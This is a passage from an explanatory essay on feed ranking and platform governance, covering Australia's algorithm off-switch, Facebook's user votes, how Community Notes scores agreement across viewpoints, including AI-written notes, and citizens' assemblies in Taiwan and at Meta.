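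Research on organ donation suggests that asking people to choose can reveal more about what they want than seeing whether they change a default. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79 per cent agreed. The opt-in figure therefore understated how willing people were. People may feel very differently about feeds, but if few of them use an off switch, that is likewise weak evidence that the rest prefer the ranking.

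Meta reported in 2025 that 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions that Instagram sets automatically for teenagers. Users that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the default from the effect of the permission rule.

Australia's notification should reach people who would never open a settings page. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reports that users will get a pop-up box with a clear choice, and that Wells said the algorithm wouldn't be "opt-in" by default. This suggests that people who close the box without answering will keep the ranked feed. The wording also matters, because "Keep seeing posts chosen for you" and "let the company track what you watch" could describe the same button. In a transcript from the Australian Government, an interviewer asked Wells whether platforms might bury the switch deep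 in their apps, and she said she would take advice from technical experts.

The law could require platforms to make users choose a feed before it loads, to word the question neutrally and test the wording on ordinary users, and to ask again after a few months, once people have tried their choice. Platforms could also have to report how many people chose each feed and how many later switched. If unusually few people switched on one platform, regulators would then know whether its users were happier or its design was worse.

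### What an off switch can't do

When someone chooses a following feed, the company no longer decides which posts deserve their attention. This helps people who distrust the company or want to see everything their friends post. But the switch doesn't let them say what they would like instead. A person who wants less anger and more local news has to choose between a ranking that may promote angry posts and a chronological list, where whoever posts most gets the most space.

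A user could unfollow angry accounts and follow local reporters, but this takes work, and it doesn't help when a friend posts both holiday photographs and political insults. An experiment on X suggests that an algorithm's effect on people's opinions can last after they turn it off.

An academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) argues that the Australian switch gives people control over only one part of a much larger system. Friends, online communities and people's own choices also expose them to harmful posts. This limits what the switch can do, but it isn't a reason to withhold it, because people still benefit from controlling part of what they see.

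A more serious problem is that the feed of followed accounts may be a worse product than a ranked feed with better values. If so, people will go back to the company's ranking, and the company can claim that they chose it freely. The Dutch ruling could make a user's choice of feed last without improving the alternative to the company's ranking. The experiments with value sliders suggest that more useful options are technically possible but would be expensive to run for millions of people.

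A law could require a third option without specifying which values it should serve. It could, for instance, require the largest platforms to accept middleware, as Fukuyama proposed, and to remember which provider a user had picked. Australia's user empowerment tools might be broad enough for that, if a minister wanted to try it. The government would still have to answer Keller's objections about privacy and cost.

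## Users deciding together: Facebook's votes, Community Notes and citizens' panels

Someone who picks a following feed or a middleware provider decides only for themselves, so the 100 people in the hostile feed example couldn't get the shared limit they needed that way. If they don't want a government or a company to set the limit, they have to agree on it themselves. They could vote, rate one another's contributions, or ask a small group to discuss the question on everyone's behalf.

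### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left. Users protested and the company backed down. Zuckerberg then promised to let users "participate meaningfully in our policies and our future". Facebook (2009) committed to obeying the result of a vote if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. It kept product decisions out of the system, so users could vote on how the company handled their data but not on what the News Feed should reward.

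*A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, covers the next three years. After the first vote, Facebook put a proposal to users only if it attracted 7,000 comments, and just two of eleven did. The table shows all three votes.

| Vote | Turnout (% of users) | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32 | 74.3% for its proposal | Adopted the proposal |
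| June 2012 | 0.04 | 86.9% against its proposal | Adopted the proposal |
| December 2012 | 0.06 | 88.1% against its proposal | Adopted the proposal |

Facebook waived its 30 per cent turnout threshold in 2009, when users agreed with the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It enforced the threshold in June 2012, when most of the 342,632 voters disagreed with the company. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) puts the number of eligible voters at 900 million.

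That November, the company proposed to stop holding votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Elliot Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice-president for communications and policy, argued that the 7,000-comment rule encouraged people to write many comments rather than good ones. He had a point, since Engelmann and colleagues found many copies of the same legal-sounding notice among the 5,269 comments they analysed. People wrongly believed the notice would stop Facebook from using their data.

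Facebook's last ballot asked users to accept or reject a single package that would end voting, introduce new message filters and let the company merge users' Instagram and Facebook data. Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) reports that 589,141 of the 668,872 people who voted wanted to keep the existing policies. The vote would have bound the company only if about 318 million people had taken part. Engadget's *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012) put the number at 300 million, more than twice the ballots cast in that year's American presidential election.

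A minimum turnout prevents a few organised users from making policy for a billion. The 589,141 objectors were less than 0.06 per cent of users. A minimum turnout also normally protects the existing rules, because nothing changes if too few people vote. But at Facebook, low turnout left the company free to change the rules as it liked, so everyone who stayed away made that outcome more likely.

Facebook also did little to raise turnout. Some users found its email in their spam folder the day after voting closed. The seven-day comment period on the final proposal included Thanksgiving. Yet Facebook knew how to get people to vote. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million users, researchers had used messages on the site to increase turnout in the American congressional elections. In a commentary, the Oxford Internet Institute called the June vote a farce and thought the company had designed it to fail.

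In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, his announcement of the June ballot, Schrage gave another reason for reviewing the system, which was that regulators in the United States and Ireland now audited how Facebook handled people's data. A company can't abolish a regulator as easily as a vote, but an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules and the law, and doesn't ask users which values the feed should serve.

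### When majorities go round in a circle

Better publicity and a lower threshold would not have solved every problem with voting. Suppose a platform's users fall into three equal groups, which rank three values for the feed as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Free expression | Community |
| 2 | Free expression | Community | Safety |
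| 3 | Community | Safety | Free expression |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer safety to free expression. Groups 1 and 2 prefer free expression to community. Groups 2 and 3 prefer community to safety. Each value therefore loses to another by two groups to one, even though every group's ranking is consistent. This is one of the cycles that Gabriel mentions. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

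Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, even if both votes are honest. If the first vote is between safety and free expression, safety wins but then loses to community. If the first vote is between free expression and community, free expression wins but then loses to safety. If the first vote is between community and safety, community wins but then loses to free expression.

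Ranking the values by points doesn't help here. If each group gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its third, every value gets 6 points. The platform could instead ask people how strongly they feel, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate.

Cycles are less of a problem when people disagree only about how much of something they want. Suppose the groups want to cut the ranking scores of hostile posts by 10, 30 and 80 per cent, and each prefers a cut closer to its own figure. A cut of 30 per cent beats 10, because two groups want at least 30, and it beats 80, because two groups want no more than 30. It therefore wins whatever the order of the votes. Users would get a clearer answer from a vote on one ranking weight than from a vote on whether safety matters more than freedom.

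A clear majority can still treat a minority badly. If 60 per cent of users voted to demote posts in a language that the other 40 per cent spoke, the rule would be unfair even though the vote produced no cycle. Votes would need limits that a majority couldn't remove, such as the human rights that Gabriel suggests as common ground.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority isn't enough, because X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same requirement for the system that has replaced the company's American fact-checkers.

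To apply this rule, the software has to work out who usually disagrees. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, then models every rating as a sum:

rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant is raters' general tendency to approve of notes, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. Raters don't state their politics, so the software estimates their viewpoints, along with all the other terms, by looking for the values that best fit the ratings. The last term accounts for any part of a note's appeal that depends on which side the rater is on. The note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after the model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, and it usually has to reach 0.40 before X will show the note.

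For example, suppose the constant is 0.20, raters have no particular leniency, and the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1. The first side loves note A and the second rejects it. Both quite like note B.

| Note | Ratings from the first side | Ratings from the second side | Average of all ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, averaging 1.00 | 10, averaging 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
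| B | 50, averaging 0.70 | 50, averaging 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

For note A, the sum is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.00 for the first side and 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0 for the second. Its helpfulness is only 0.30, so it stays hidden. X would show note B, although its average rating is lower. The real software also shrinks its estimates towards zero, so its figures would differ a little, but the 90 people who rated note A helpful still couldn't get it shown by recruiting more raters from their own side.

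This protects a large minority better than a vote would, but it does less for a small group that both sides dislike. If left and right both approve of a note that misrepresents a religious sect, the model will still count this as broad agreement, because the sect's members are too few to form a side of their own. One side may also reject an accurate note about its own candidate, so readers will see the false post without a correction.

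### How accurate, how fast and how often

The notes that X does show seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and research showing that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run the programme at X, but outsiders conducted the studies they cite.

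A note can prevent only the reposts that haven't happened yet. If a false post is going to get 1,000 reposts and already has 700 when the note appears, a note that cuts later reposts by 46 per cent prevents 138 of the other 300, or about 14 per cent of the total. Notes often appear late because somebody must notice the post and write a note, and enough people must rate it. X uses AI systems to write notes on posts that users have flagged, but in June 2026, half of the posts with the strongest demand for a note were more than ten hours old when they reached those systems.

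Most proposed notes never reach the "helpful" status they need to appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that, among notes proposed between February and early May 2026, 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone reached that status, compared with 14.1 per cent of those written by AI. Before AI writers arrived, the overall share fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

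Notes can stay hidden because too few people rate them, as well as because raters disagree. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer. Facebook's votes also suffered from low turnout, but they needed 318 million voters, which is a much harder target to reach.

### Who steers the notes

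Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while ratings from human volunteers still determine which ones appear. A year later, X was showing 86 per cent more notes a day. The company's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026, and its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. This is an efficient use of volunteers' time, but it gives the company more influence over what they vote on.

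Before the Community Writer attempts a note on a post, a model predicts whether raters would approve one. In the largest group of posts, the model let through only 17 per cent. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that it screened out about a quarter of the posts in that group on which people wrote successful notes. The software also deletes its proposed notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A system that avoids likely failures will tend to avoid the most divisive posts. Volunteers can still write notes on the posts it skips, and 30 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

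X has also tried "collaborative notes", which its language model Grok drafts and then revises after raters suggest changes. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions that X had produced by 5 May 2026. The revisions made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8 per cent reached helpful status. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, while the typical human-written note had 23. Their raters were more polarised than other raters and far more active, averaging 936 ratings each compared with 252.

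The language model selects which of the users' suggestions to use. It at least partly adopted 37.7 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a moral judgement. That is sensible for a note about facts, but it would be a serious limitation if a platform used the same method to let people decide which values its feed should reflect.

Raters can also manipulate the result. Suppose 15 of the 50 people on the second side agree to rate note B as unhelpful, whatever they think of it. Their side's average falls from 0.70 to 0.49, the note's helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.395, and X no longer shows it. In this simple version, 15 people out of 100 can block a note that everyone else quite likes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* concludes that a small fraction of bad raters could also suppress helpful notes under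 X's real algorithm.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. The paper proposes giving more influence to higher-quality raters, which should make sabotage harder. The platform would then have to justify how it measured quality.

X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and ratings, and De and colleagues ran the official code on the programme's whole history. Outsiders could therefore catch the company if it secretly hid a note that had passed. But nothing requires X to keep the formula, the threshold or the programme. In February 2025, Musk said that governments and the media were gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix it.

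The same model could in principle rank posts, by raising those that people on both sides found worthwhile above those that appealed to only one. But it might also bury an early warning or an unpopular cause that neither side supported yet, so a platform would do better to use the score as one factor in its ranking than to rank by it alone.

### Taiwan's citizens' assembly

The results of voting and rating both depend on who chooses to take part. A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this by inviting a random group of people, who are given time to learn about a question before they answer it. On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held one online about how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information and deepfakes. It worked with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

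*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, a report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how the government recruited participants by sending 200,000 text messages at random, which drew 1,760 valid replies. The organisers then chose a group that matched the population by sex, age and region. 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups of people who worked in digital jobs.

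Participants received a handbook of arguments for and against each proposal, which seven experts had helped to review. During the group discussions, software tracked speaking time and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group then chose questions for a panel of experts. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions, and the table shows the percentage who gave a score of 6 or more. The earlier figures are calculated from the later figures and the changes, which the ministry reports.

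| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| An independent, representative group of citizens should oversee fact-checking | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1 | 55.6 |

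Support for disclosing algorithms changed the most, falling by 27.5 percentage points. People may have learned that spammers could exploit the details, as X claims, or an expert may have persuaded them. Whatever the reason, a survey taken before the discussion would have given the government a misleadingly simple answer.

The first two rows are less useful because participants could approve each proposal separately and didn't have to choose between them. At least 71.5 per cent must have agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that the government should. Separate approval avoids a voting cycle but leaves the hardest decision to the officials who read the results.

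The random invitations also didn't produce a representative group. Fewer than 1 per cent of the messages led to a valid reply, and 88 per cent of participants had been to college. Nearly 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 53.6 per cent of employees nationally. Nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The organisers adjusted the results for age, sex and region, but this can't make up for the shortage of people with little schooling if their views differ from those of graduates of the same age.

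Even so, such an assembly is harder to pack than a Facebook vote. A campaign can urge a million supporters to vote on Facebook, but it can't choose who receives the organisers' text messages. The people best placed to manipulate an assembly are those who write the handbook, choose the experts and word the proposals. In Taiwan, the ministry and its partners set the four topics in advance, though outside experts reviewed the material.

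On 17 April, the ministry put the participants' concerns to large international companies, which responded positively to the idea of letting its evaluation centre test their language models. The ministry also linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law, which parliament passed that July. The law made platforms responsible for keeping fraudulent advertisements off their services and required labels on advertisements with deepfakes of people. The ministry says these duties match what the public expected, but that doesn't show that the assembly caused them. The duties apply to advertisements, and platforms still decide the order of ordinary posts.

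### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used the same method, called deliberative polling, for its own questions. James Fishkin, who now directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it in the late 1980s. Meta's first forum with the lab was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to the lab.

In October 2023, over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Social Media Today reports that majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive effect. Most participants also accepted chatbots that remember past conversations, as long as users know. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa considered how AI agents should behave, according to Meta. These forums reached people in countries that American companies rarely consult and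 gave them far more time to think than a pop-up survey does.

Meta chose the subjects of the three forums, none of which covered what Facebook's feed should reward. The company says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", but that does not commit it to changing anything. Zuckerberg did not have to consult a forum before he dropped the American fact-checkers.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that designed and ran the 2023 forum, concluded from its work that such forums are feasible and produce concrete recommendations. Meta sponsored that forum, so the consultancy had an interest in its success. A better measure would be a list of the recommendations Meta adopted, changed or rejected, with reasons. Outsiders could then look for cases in which a forum led Meta to do something it didn't already want to do.

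### Making a joint decision count

In *What would it take to turn Facebook into a democracy?*, Engelmann and Herzog observe that users and employees have hardly any say in the company's strategy. Holding more votes or forums won't change this if the company can pick the question and ignore the answer. A platform needs to give up some control before it knows the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to do what Facebook did with its threshold.

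A law could require this without specifying any values. It could make the largest platforms put questions such as how strongly to demote hostile posts to a random panel every year, and let an independent body write the briefing. Engelmann and colleagues want several third parties to present competing accounts, since voters can't judge an issue well if they hear only the company's version. The panel could propose two or three settings along one scale, which would avoid a voting cycle, and users could vote on them inside the app. The platform would have to keep the winning setting for a fixed period and publish its effects.

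A minimum turnout would still be reasonable, but the existing setting should stay in place if too few people voted. Opponents of a change could then have a reason not to vote. If the minimum is 30 votes out of 100, for example, and 20 people favour a change while 12 oppose it, the change passes if all 32 vote but fails if the 12 opponents stay at home. Letting a second random panel make the final decision would remove this incentive, and each member's vote would matter far more than one vote among a billion.

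The law would also have to settle who can take part in the decision. In a worldwide vote of Facebook's users, people in a few large countries could set the rules for everyone else. A national vote would avoid that, and a panel recruited from the whole population, as Taiwan's was, can include people who don't use the platform.
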